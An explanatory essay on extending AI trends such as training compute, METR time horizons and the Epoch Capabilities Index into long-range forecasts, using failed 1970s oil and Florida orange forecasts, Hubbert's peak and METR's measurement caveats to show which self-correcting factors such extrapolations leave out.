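# Extending AI trends into long-range forecasts, and the self-correcting factors such forecasts leave out

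## What a trend forecast is, and which AI trends people extend

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by assuming it will keep changing as it has so far. The forecaster collects a series of measurements, fits a line to them and extends the line to a later date. The forecast's accuracy depends on whether the causes of the past growth continue, which the line does not show.

The best-known trend forecast is about computer chips. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling about once a year and predicted that the doubling would continue. As The Indian Express recounts in *How do you measure an AI boom?*, this pattern, known as Moore's law, held for more than 50 years, although the doublings soon came more slowly than once a year. Forecasters now extend AI trends in the same way, using the computing power that goes into training or the length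 of task a model can finish to estimate what 2030 or 2035 might look like.

The alternative is to assume that nothing much will change, and people do this more often than they notice. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a set of teaching notes on forecasting, gives an example from February 2020. Someone who assumed the number of free intensive-care beds would stay the same saw no reason to worry, while someone who drew a line through the recent Covid cases expected trouble. Both extended the past in a simple way, but they reached different conclusions because they picked different series.

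### Steady growth and the log scale

Suppose a quantity grows by the same factor $g$ every year. After $t$ years it has gone from $x_0$ to

$$x(t) = x_0 \cdot g^t$$

which curves more and more steeply upward on an ordinary chart. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log_{10} x(t) = \log_{10} x_0 + t \cdot \log_{10} g$$

and this is the equation of a straight line. A log scale builds the conversion into the axis: each step up multiplies (1, 10, 100) instead of adding (1, 2, 3), so growth by a constant factor comes out straight. The slope, $\log_{10} g$, is the number of orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, that the quantity gains per year.

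Many forecasters quote a doubling time instead of a yearly factor. If a quantity doubles every $T$ months, it doubles $12/T$ times a year, so its yearly factor is $g = 2^{12/T}$. For example, a quantity that doubles every 7 months doubles about 1.71 times a year and grows by a factor of $2^{1.71}$, or about 3.3. The doubling time for a given yearly factor is $T = 12 \cdot \log 2 / \log g$.

| Doubling time | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Factor after six years |
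|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 0.90 | about 260,000 |
| 5.2 months | 5 | 0.70 | about 15,000 |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 0.52 | about 1,250 |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 0.40 | about 256 |

A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of seven months when the true one is nine will predict a value about 30% too high after one year, and nearly five times the true value after six years.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, gives the usual explanation for exponential growth in its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, which is that it arises when the amount added is proportional to the amount already there. A company that reinvests a fixed share of its profits can grow this way.

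### The series that AI forecasts extend

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI model. Researchers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Training compute is what a developer uses to make a model, as opposed to running the finished model for users, which is called inference. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's 90% range for the growth rate runs from fourfold to sixfold a year. Over five years, the low end gives a factor of about 1,000 and the high end nearly 8,000.

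Total computing capacity, a separate series, covers all the world's AI chips, regardless of owner or use. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold in a quarter now have, together, about 2.5 times the computing power of those sold in the same quarter a year earlier, so the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. In 2023, it was growing by a factor of roughly six per year.

Capability scores measure what models can do. The most quoted is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which the agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the agent has roughly even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. AI agents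 usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the figure as how long a model can work alone.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of 12 hours, as Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). (METR's error range for the second figure runs from 5 to 66 hours.) That 180-fold increase amounts to seven and a half doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. Over the whole record, which begins with models from 2019, METR (2026) finds a longer doubling time of 196 days, which people usually round to seven months. By May 2026 the best score had reached about sixteen hours, as Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and METR regards anything above that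 as unreliable on the tasks it was then using. In November METR added much longer tasks, and the write-up, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The other common score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number so that forecasters can compare models from different years. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, the highest in the data Epoch AI used that September. The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, the release date of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

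Whether AI progress is "linear" or "exponential" depends partly on the units. ECI rises in a straight line on an ordinary axis, while the time horizon does so on a log axis. Both trends can hold because, when Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, close to the pace in Lee's figures.

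*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends a seven-month doubling of the 80% time horizon six years forward and projects AI systems "over 1000 times as capable" as today's. The arithmetic is right, but only task length grows a thousandfold, and a task that takes a thousand times longer need not be a thousand times harder. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

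The last kind of series measures effects, such as revenue, spending, jobs and economic output. For example, the AI developer Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and that spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Spending is an awkward case because it results from past progress and also pays for the next round of chips.

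To forecast training compute from total capacity, one has to assume that leading developers will keep getting enough of the world's chips. To forecast capability from training compute, one must also assume that larger training runs will keep producing better models. Training compute and capability are correlated, but only loosely. On GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, Epoch AI finds that training compute accounts for a bit under half of the variation in models' scores (an R² of 0.45).

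The step from capability to jobs is even less certain. METR states that an 8-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because METR's test tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and have clear success criteria. In the November update, METR's staff had models design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So a forecast that starts from chips and ends at employment extends several trends at once. If it depended on three steps, each with an independent 80% chance of holding, all three would hold about half the time.

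### Responses that bend the line

A self-correcting factor is a response that grows as a trend continues and pushes against it. When a bakery becomes popular, its queue gets longer and eventually puts some people off. A self-reinforcing factor also grows with the trend, but speeds it up. The more people use a messaging app, the more reason their friends have to join.

Both kinds matter for AI. Heavy buying of chips can raise their price. In the other direction, a model that helps with AI research can make the next model arrive sooner, which then helps more. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a METR investigation which found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that most of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

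A fitted line already includes any feedback that worked at a steady strength during the years of measurement. The forecast can fail when feedback that was weak in those years becomes strong later. Early in 2020, Covid cases were doubling about every 4.5 days, and *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* calculates that everyone on Earth would have been infected within four months if that trend had continued. People and governments reacted, and the spread slowed.

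Trends can also speed up. Before reasoning models, the ECI record rose by about 6 points a year. Someone who extended only the trend for non-reasoning models in February 2025 would have expected a score of about 144 by June 2026. The actual record was almost 19 points higher. The earlier measurements were fine, but reasoning models had added a new source of improvement.

Three years is a sensible boundary between short-range and long-range AI forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that a data center drawing a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity of 2028 is already on order or under construction, and forecasters can count it. Over longer periods, chipmakers have time to respond by building factories, legislators by passing laws, and investors by changing their minds. One trend can also limit another. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimates that a single leading training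 run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it lasts. If training compute grows fivefold a year and capacity 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year and passes 100% in a little over five years. Longer training runs could delay this, but otherwise training compute has to grow more slowly or capacity has to grow faster. Epoch AI also says that once the leading developers hold a much larger share of the world's compute, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the world makes chips.

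### The case for starting from the line

Epoch AI gives the fullest defence of extrapolating trends in the same report, which Google DeepMind commissioned. Its rule is to look at how a quantity has grown recently, investigate the causes, and assume the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason it can't.

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and a forecaster who extended the trend in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. Epoch AI cites this record and examines the possible obstacles (money, data, electric power and chips), finding none that would clearly stop the trend before 2030. It therefore expects the largest models of 2030 to use about a thousand times the compute of the largest in 2025. It also claims that once AI performance on a task starts to improve with scale, it usually keeps improving.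 The possible disruptions to these trends that it takes most seriously are a change in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of AI research.

Alternatives to extending trends have not clearly done better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, reports that the median expert in a large survey expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047. A survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. Opinion that shifts this much in a year is a poor basis for a forecast. People who see a slowdown can be wrong too. In 2022 the lecture *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* compared two successive record-holding models and suggested that growth in training compute had dropped from tenfold a year to twofold. Growth had slowed, but Epoch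 AI's longer series puts it at fivefold a year.

Epoch AI also acknowledges the method's limits. It gives no date for AI that matches skilled humans at every cognitive task, and the method works only for tasks on which models have begun to make progress. Its example of a task with little improvement so far was proving a substantial new theorem without help, which it considered plausible before 2030. About a year after the report, Rodriguez recounts, AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. A forecast made only from the existing curves would not have covered that result.

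The weak point in Epoch AI's rule is the word "obvious". It seems fair to put the burden of proof on whoever predicts a break in a trend over two or three years, but over ten, the responses that matter most may be ones that nobody can see yet. The 2020 test also covered only four years, when training runs were far cheaper than the ones Epoch AI projects for 2030. Extending the trend line is a good place to start, but longer forecasts need more work beyond that.

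A long-range AI forecast is naturally built in steps. The forecaster starts with two failed forecasts from the 1970s, one that oil would run out and another that Florida would grow too cold for oranges, to learn what to ask about any trend. Next, the forecaster checks the measurements, since an error there affects everything built on them. The forecaster then splits compute growth into its causes and asks what could slow or speed up each one, such as chip prices, training data, regulation and AI's own part in AI research. After that, the forecaster works out how AI capabilities would affect work and the economy, and only then gives a range of dates.

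## Why the oil forecast and the orange forecast failed

*Why Think Twice?*, a short web essay from about 2007, gives two examples of forecasts that extended a trend too far. In 1975 its author's science teacher showed the class a film that claimed to prove the world's oil would run out in fifteen years. The essay also says that a cooling trend in the 1970s led some scientists to announce that Florida would be too cold for oranges by the 1980s. Both forecasts were wrong, since the world still had oil in 1990 and Florida still grew oranges.

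The essay attributes both failures to extending a trend and ignoring whatever might push against it. It names neither the film nor the scientists, so both stories need checking against better sources. The oil story is mostly accurate. The orange story is weaker because few climate papers of the 1970s predicted cooling, and Florida later lost about 95% of its orange crop anyway, mainly to a disease.

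### The arithmetic of running out

The film's date matches a calculation in the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about whether population and industry could keep growing on a finite planet. A table in the book shows how long the known reserves of 19 fuels and minerals would last. For petroleum it gives 455 billion barrels, enough for 31 years at the rate of use around 1970, about 40 million barrels a day. But use was growing by about 3.9% a year, so these reserves would run out sooner.

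To see how much sooner, call the reserves $R$, the first year's use $U$ and the growth rate $g$. After $t$ years, people use oil at a rate of $Ue^{gt}$ a year. The total they have used by year $T$ is

$$\int_0^T U e^{gt}\,dt = \frac{U}{g}\left(e^{gT} - 1\right)$$

and the oil is gone when this total equals $R$. Solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + gR/U)}{g}$$

With $R/U = 31$ and $g = 0.039$, the part in brackets is 2.21, its logarithm is 0.79, and $T$ is about 20 years. Twenty years from 1970 is 1990, or fifteen years from 1975.

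The book repeats the calculation with five times the reserves to allow for new discoveries. The part in brackets becomes 7.05, and $T$ rises to only about 50 years. Because of the logarithm, each further doubling of a large stock adds roughly $\ln 2/g$ years, which is 18 years at 3.9% growth. The book concludes that the exact size of the earth's limits hardly matters when use grows exponentially. That is correct if $g$ stays the same, but if use stopped growing, the fivefold reserves would last 155 years instead of 50.

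### Whether the book made a forecast

Critics have often cited the table as a failed prediction. Resilience's *Revisiting The Limits to Growth* quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article which says the book put the world's oil at 550 billion barrels and predicted it would run out by 1990. The table's figure is 455 billion, and it lists a 50-year estimate next to the 20-year one. The French engineer Jean-Marc Jancovici argues in a commentary on *The limits to growth* that the table only recorded what people knew about reserves at the time and predicted nothing.

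Jancovici's defence goes a little too far, since the Club of Rome book describes its growth-adjusted figure as the "probable lifetime" of a resource if consumption keeps growing at the current rate. But the book also warns that the real outcome will depend on production costs, new technology, consumer demand and substitutes, and describes a computer model that includes them. Its example is chromium, which would last about 400 years at constant use and 95 years if use kept growing at the rate of the time. In the model, chromium lasts 125 years. Its price stays low for decades while mining technology improves, then climbs steeply, and buyers use less or switch to other metals. Doubling the reserves in the model adds only 20 years.

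The responses missing from the film were already in print three years before the class saw it. The table's figure for gold is also a good reason not to read the table literally. It lists nine years of supply, but mines were still producing gold in 1980 and still are.

### What happened to the oil

Oil reserves are only the oil that companies have found and can extract profitably with current technology, so they can grow when the price rises or the technology improves. By the end of 2025, the world's proven reserves had reached 1.573 trillion barrels, according to BB.LV's *Oil Exists* (2026), which cites the annual bulletin of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization. This was 7.3 billion barrels more than a year earlier and about three and a half times the 1970 figure.

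The reserve figures warrant some caution because OPEC's members held 79% of the reserves counted in S&P Global's *OPEC nudges up global oil reserves estimate, despite capex fears* (2025), and outsiders cannot easily check what their governments report. In the latest bulletin, the United Arab Emirates gained exactly 7 billion barrels and Iraq lost exactly 5 billion, which looks more like revised estimates than drilling results. But even a large correction would leave far more oil than the film allowed for, because the world has already burned much more than 455 billion barrels.

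Oil use grew too, but more slowly than the table assumed. It reached 103 million barrels a day in 2025, according to BOFIT's *Global energy demand continued to rise last year* (2026). That works out to growth of roughly 1.7% a year since 1970. At 3.9% a year, use would have reached about 340 million barrels a day.

We can use these figures to separate the effect of new oil from the effect of slower growth. If use had grown at a steady 1.7% a year, the world would have burned about 1.3 trillion barrels between 1970 and 2025. Adding today's reserves gives 2.9 trillion barrels, roughly the amount that turned out to be available from 1970 onward. The table below shows the formula's results for three stock sizes.

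| Oil available from 1970 | No growth in use | 1.7% growth a year | 3.9% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 455 billion barrels (known reserves in 1970) | 31 years | 25 years | 20 years |
| 2.3 trillion barrels (five times as much) | 155 years | 76 years | 50 years |
| 2.9 trillion barrels (used since 1970 plus reserves now) | 198 years | 87 years | 56 years |

The world would be running out of oil in about 2026 if it had all the extra oil but growth in consumption had not slowed. If growth had slowed but there had been no extra oil, the world would have run out in 1995. Both changes together push the date into the 2050s, but that date is no more trustworthy than the earlier forecast date of 1990, because it assumes that reserves will never grow again.

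### The three missing responses

*Why Think Twice?* lists three effects of a higher price that the film left out: producers look for more oil, drivers and factories use less, and other energy sources become more attractive.

The search for more oil shows up in the figures. The world produced 74.85 million barrels of crude a day in 2025, or about 27 billion over the year, according to Rigzone's *OPEC Report Shows Oil Demand Reached Over 105MMBpd in 2025*. Reserves still rose by 7 billion barrels, so companies and governments must have added around 35 billion through discoveries and revised estimates.

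Demand fell early. The price of crude roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974 and more than doubled again around 1979, and world oil use fell by about a tenth between 1979 and 1983. Both price rises started with political events, an Arab embargo and the Iranian revolution, rather than depletion. Slower economic growth and government fuel-economy rules also contributed to the later slowdown in demand. Demand growth is still slowing. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts growth in 2025 at only 0.7%, although BOFIT's figure, from a different statistical review, is 1.3%.

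Substitutes have so far slowed the growth of oil use without reversing it, which is less than the essay suggests. After the 1970s many power companies switched from oil to coal, gas and nuclear energy, but cars, trucks and planes mostly kept using oil. BOFIT also reports that solar power generation grew by as much as 30% in 2025, while fossil fuels still supplied 86% of the world's energy.

The price of oil has never followed a smooth path toward scarcity. Brent crude, the international benchmark, started 2026 at about $61 a barrel after losing nearly 20% in a year, according to Reuters' *Oil inches up following biggest annual loss since 2020* (2026). War in the Gulf then drove it as high as $115. By December 3 it had fallen to about $93, according to The Business Times' *Oil settles US$2 per barrel lower as market weighs mounting supply* (2026), and several banks and agencies expected a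 surplus in 2027. Even at $61, oil costs well over its 1970 price after adjusting for inflation, and the world avoided running out partly by paying more.

### Hubbert's peak, a limit that did bind

One famous forecast of a limit on oil was right for decades. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Shell, predicted that oil production in the United States would peak between about 1965 and 1970. He also started from a fixed stock of oil, but he estimated when output would stop rising, which happens long before the oil runs out.

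In the mathematical form that Hubbert later gave the idea, the total oil produced so far, $Q$, follows an S-curve, meaning growth that looks exponential at first and later levels off at a ceiling. The ceiling is the total that companies will ever recover, $Q_\infty$:

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = kQ\left(1 - \frac{Q}{Q_\infty}\right)$$

While $Q$ is small, the bracket is close to 1 and production grows at the steady rate $k$, which is a straight line on a log scale. Production peaks when $Q$ reaches half of $Q_\infty$, then falls. Hubbert first tried a total of 150 billion barrels, which put the peak at about 1965, and raising the total by a third, to 200 billion, delayed the peak by only about five years, to about 1970.

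US production did peak in 1970. Prices then soared and companies drilled many more wells, but apart from a partial recovery when Alaska's big field opened, output kept falling until 2008, when it was about half the peak. Americans filled the gap with imports. High prices did bring out more oil worldwide, but someone who predicted in 1975 that they would do so in the United States would have been wrong for more than thirty years.

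The decline ended because producers found a way to extract oil from shale, by drilling sideways through the rock and fracturing it with high-pressure fluid. US output passed its 1970 record in 2018. Reuters reports that it reached 13.87 million barrels a day in October 2025, and it was still setting weekly records in late 2026. Hubbert's $Q_\infty$ had depended on the technology of his time, as did the reserves in the 1972 table.

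Oil is still finite. Do the Math's *Ruthless Extrapolation*, an essay by a physicist, compares fossil fuels to an inheritance that can be spent only once, and predicts that their use will peak this century. It also describes the Kennecott mines in Alaska, where prospectors in 1900 found ore that was up to 70% copper, compared with less than 1% in most copper ore today. The mines had closed for good by 1938, although the world went on producing copper. Particular deposits do run out, and the rich ones tend to go first. The 1990 forecast was wrong about the date, which is what anyone planning ahead needed to know.

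### The cooling of the 1970s

The cooling behind the orange forecast was real. In 1963 the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell used records from nearly 200 weather stations to show that the world had warmed from the 1880s until about 1940 and had cooled since then. After unusually harsh winters in Asia and parts of North America in 1972 and 1973, the press reported on the cooling. *Newsweek* reported in 1975 that it would reduce farm output for the rest of the century.

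Scientists at the time mostly expected warming. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008), in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, searched scientific journals for papers from 1965 to 1979 that dealt with climate change over the coming decades or century. They found 7 that pointed to cooling, 44 to warming and 20 that were neutral. The warming papers also received about six times as many citations as the cooling papers. None of the predictions they describe mentions Florida or its oranges, so if a scientist did make that forecast, it was far from the mainstream.

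Even some magazine articles were careful. In 1975, *Science News* reported that the cooling was real but that scientists knew too little about its causes to justify extrapolating it. A year later, two researchers pointed out that thermometers in the Southern Hemisphere showed warming, so the supposedly global trend came mainly from the north.

The cooling had lasted about thirty years, longer than any AI series in this field, although press coverage after the cold winters mistook a few cold years for a trend. Even a record that long was not enough to tell whether the cooling would continue. Researchers had to work out what was causing it and whether that cause would stay stronger than the others.

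Climate scientists were weighing two main influences on global temperature. Dust and other fine particles from industry (aerosols) reflect sunlight and cool the planet, while carbon dioxide traps heat and warms it. In 1971 Rasool and Schneider calculated that a fourfold rise in aerosols could be enough to start an ice age. Although their calculation used a physical mechanism, it was wrong because it overestimated the cooling from aerosols and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide. By 1978 James Hansen and colleagues had tested a model on the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung, which threw particles into the air, and the model correctly reproduced the size and timing of the cooling that followed. They concluded that greenhouse warming had become the stronger influence.

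Projections of global warming come from physical models, not from extending a temperature line, so *Why Think Twice?* is mistaken when it suggests that the more extreme ones probably rest on the same error as the orange forecast. As Peterson and colleagues recount, a 1967 climate model calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 2°C, and in 1979 an expert panel put the range at 1.5 to 4.5°C. Anyone who had extended the temperature record of the previous few decades would have predicted more cooling. The physicists predicted that the cooling would reverse, and the world has warmed since.

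### What happened to the oranges

The orange forecast may have looked correct for a few years in the 1980s, because severe freezes in December 1983, January 1985 and December 1989 killed groves across central Florida. But a freeze takes only a few very cold nights, which can happen whether the average temperature is rising or falling. Growers replanted farther south, and Florida's harvest reached a record 244 million boxes in the 1997–98 season, according to Blue Book Services' *Florida citrus projected at century-low levels*.

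Someone who extended that recovery in 1998 would have made a much worse mistake than those who forecast cold. The insect that spreads citrus greening, a disease that weakens and eventually kills the trees, was already in Florida that year, according to WLRN's *Florida citrus production edges higher despite weather extremes* (2026). Scientists confirmed the disease there in 2005. Hurricanes and housing development removed more groves. Florida produced 12.95 million boxes of oranges in the 2025–26 season, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Citrus Fruits 2025 Summary* (2026). That is about 5% of the record.

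Cold still does some of the damage. *Winter freezes cut Florida orange forecast by 23 percent* (Espinoza Gutiérrez, 2026) reports that after hard freezes in early 2026, the department's first forecast for the new season was 10 million boxes, a drop of 23%. But a fall of 3 million boxes is small next to the loss of more than 230 million since 1998. A forecaster in the 1970s would have been right to worry about Florida's oranges, but would have focused on cold when the main threat was an insect that had not yet arrived.

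### Four questions to ask about a trend

The two cases suggest four questions. Forecasters should use the answers to adjust a trend line, not to replace it with a hunch. *Generalizing from One Trend*, an essay on forecasting errors, describes the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The prediction failed because food production kept up with population. One reader replied that simple trend projection still did better than pundits in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political and economic forecasts.

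Oil reserves grew because companies had a reason to look for more oil and improve their methods, even though the amount in the earth's crust did not change. A forecaster who reads that something will run out should check whether the number describes a fixed stock or one that grows with price. Forecasts that AI developers will run out of training text depend on this distinction.

A response that takes ten years hardly affects a three-year forecast but can ruin a twenty-year one. Drivers can cut back within weeks of a price rise, but a new orange tree takes three to five years to bear fruit, according to FreshPlaza's *Florida orange harvest forecast at lowest level since 1930*. Growers waited nearly 20 years for the first orange variety that resists greening. FreshFruitPortal's *US citrus final 2026 season forecast is up, showing sector resilience* reports that the department has only recently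 cleared it for planting. US oil production took 48 years to pass its 1970 record. In AI, the price of chips can rise within weeks of a shortage, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

**Is the trend longer than the ordinary fluctuations?** *Why Think Twice?* includes a joke about a scientist on his first visit to the sea, who measures the water rising by a foot an hour and predicts a 700-foot rise within a month. He had watched for a few hours, and the tide takes about twelve to rise and fall. The test is harder to apply when nobody knows how long the fluctuations last, as with climate in 1975. The same difficulty arises with AI, because the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept its current pace only since September 2024, and there is no long history to show whether bursts like this are normal.

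**What mechanism drives the trend?** *Ruthless Extrapolation* traces the time it took to cross the Atlantic. Ships got faster by 1.2% a year for a few hundred years, a trend that would have cut the crossing to 37 hours by about 2012. No ship can do that, but aircraft, a new mechanism that the ship trend left out, had long since beaten it. Flying times then improved by 5.7% a year, which would have produced a 19-minute crossing by the same date. Instead they stopped improving at about three hours with Concorde, and then got longer because the airlines that flew it could not do so profitably. Extrapolating the flying times left out the cost of pushing an existing mechanism further.

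## Checking the measurements and the fit before extending the line

METR estimates the time horizon in several stages rather than measuring it directly, and an error at any stage can change the forecast date.

### How METR builds the trend line

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score automatically. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the original paper, used 170 tasks, and Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, uses 228. For most tasks, METR sets the length, $t$, at the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would.

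An AI agent then tries each task, usually six times. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success, $p$, to the length of the task:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and a higher $\alpha$ means a better chance at any length. When $p$ is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is

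$$h = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

For the 80% horizon, the left side is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, so this horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of $2^{1.39/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.7, it is about a quarter as long.

The smooth curve doesn't show how much results vary between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks that were 90 minutes to 3 hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

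METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Fithian points out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so it did not build the exponential growth into its method.

### Errors in the human times

The human times are less reliable than the chart suggests. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead. Of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5. The older set had 14 tasks of that length, so the number of long tasks more than doubled while the number with human times fell from 6 to 5.

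If every human time is too high by the same factor, every horizon is too high by that factor too, but the doubling time doesn't change. On a log scale, the whole line moves up and its slope stays the same. The slope is wrong when the error depends on the length of the task. For instance, if experts overestimate how long people need for long tasks but not for short ones, newer models look better than they are and the trend looks too fast.

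ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, treating the human completion times as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress at the pace since 2023. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because METR's average leaves out people who would have needed longer.

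ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If METR did, its measured times for the long tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need, and horizons have been growing faster than METR reports.

Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty, since Fithian's curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The record rose from 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, mostly inside that flat stretch, so the tenfold rise probably overstates how much the models improved. Gains since then have been on harder tasks, beyond the flat stretch, so the uneven scale is unlikely to explain the recent speed-up.

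*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more basic objection that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better, so they cannot settle whether AI capability is accelerating. METR tries to solve this by using human time, but the flat stretch shows that this does not fully succeed. The safest response is to forecast the horizon itself and argue separately about what a longer horizon would mean.

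In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin doubts that the graph means much. He objects that the sample of human testers is small and biased and that the tasks are contrived. METR acknowledges much of the second point. Its tasks rarely involve other people or AI agents, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences, and the agents it tests do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. These shortcomings affect the meaning of a given horizon more than the growth rate, since METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons.

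### The ceiling at 16 hours

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and Lee explains that this left METR with little to limit the estimate from above. That is why the estimate's error range ran up to 66 hours.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the task set as nearly saturated. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap almost completely, so these two readings cannot show whether Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6, or by how much.

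If several later models had also scored about 16 hours on these tasks, the test would have caused an apparent plateau.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to the set. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment. For example, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

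Forecasters should be careful about joining results from a new set of tasks to results from an old one. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though METR was testing mostly the same models. Both doubling times are within the earlier margin of error, but over seven doublings the difference comes to about eight months. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after publishing these doubling times.

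### Which years to fit

The doubling time depends even more on which year the line starts in. METR gets 196 days using data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

Suppose someone wants to know when models will reach a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon has to grow 125-fold, or about seven doublings ($\log_2 125 \approx 7$). The table shows how long this takes if the true starting point is 16 hours, and if it is at either end of the interval for Mythos Preview.

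| Years fitted | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 8.5 hours | From 16 hours | From 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 4.2 years | 3.7 years | 2.8 years |
| 2023 onward | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 2.8 years | 2.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 2024 onward | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.9 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

Counting from May 2026, the dates range from the summer of 2027 to the summer of 2030. Uncertainty about the starting point shifts the date by about a year at the 131-day rate, and the choice between the two longer windows shifts it by slightly more. All nine figures depend on growth staying exponential.

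Even the longest window can give a misleading trend. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so its 196-day figure combines old estimates for those models with new estimates for the rest. The figure also averages over a period when developers were improving models in a different way. The shortest window covers only about two years, so a few unusually good or bad models can change its slope.

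The most important thing to check is why growth sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers can't keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, as rapidly as they have been once it makes up a large share of their computing budgets.

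The slowdown had not appeared at Anthropic by the autumn of 2026. Benchmark scores there were still rising at about twice their earlier pace, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

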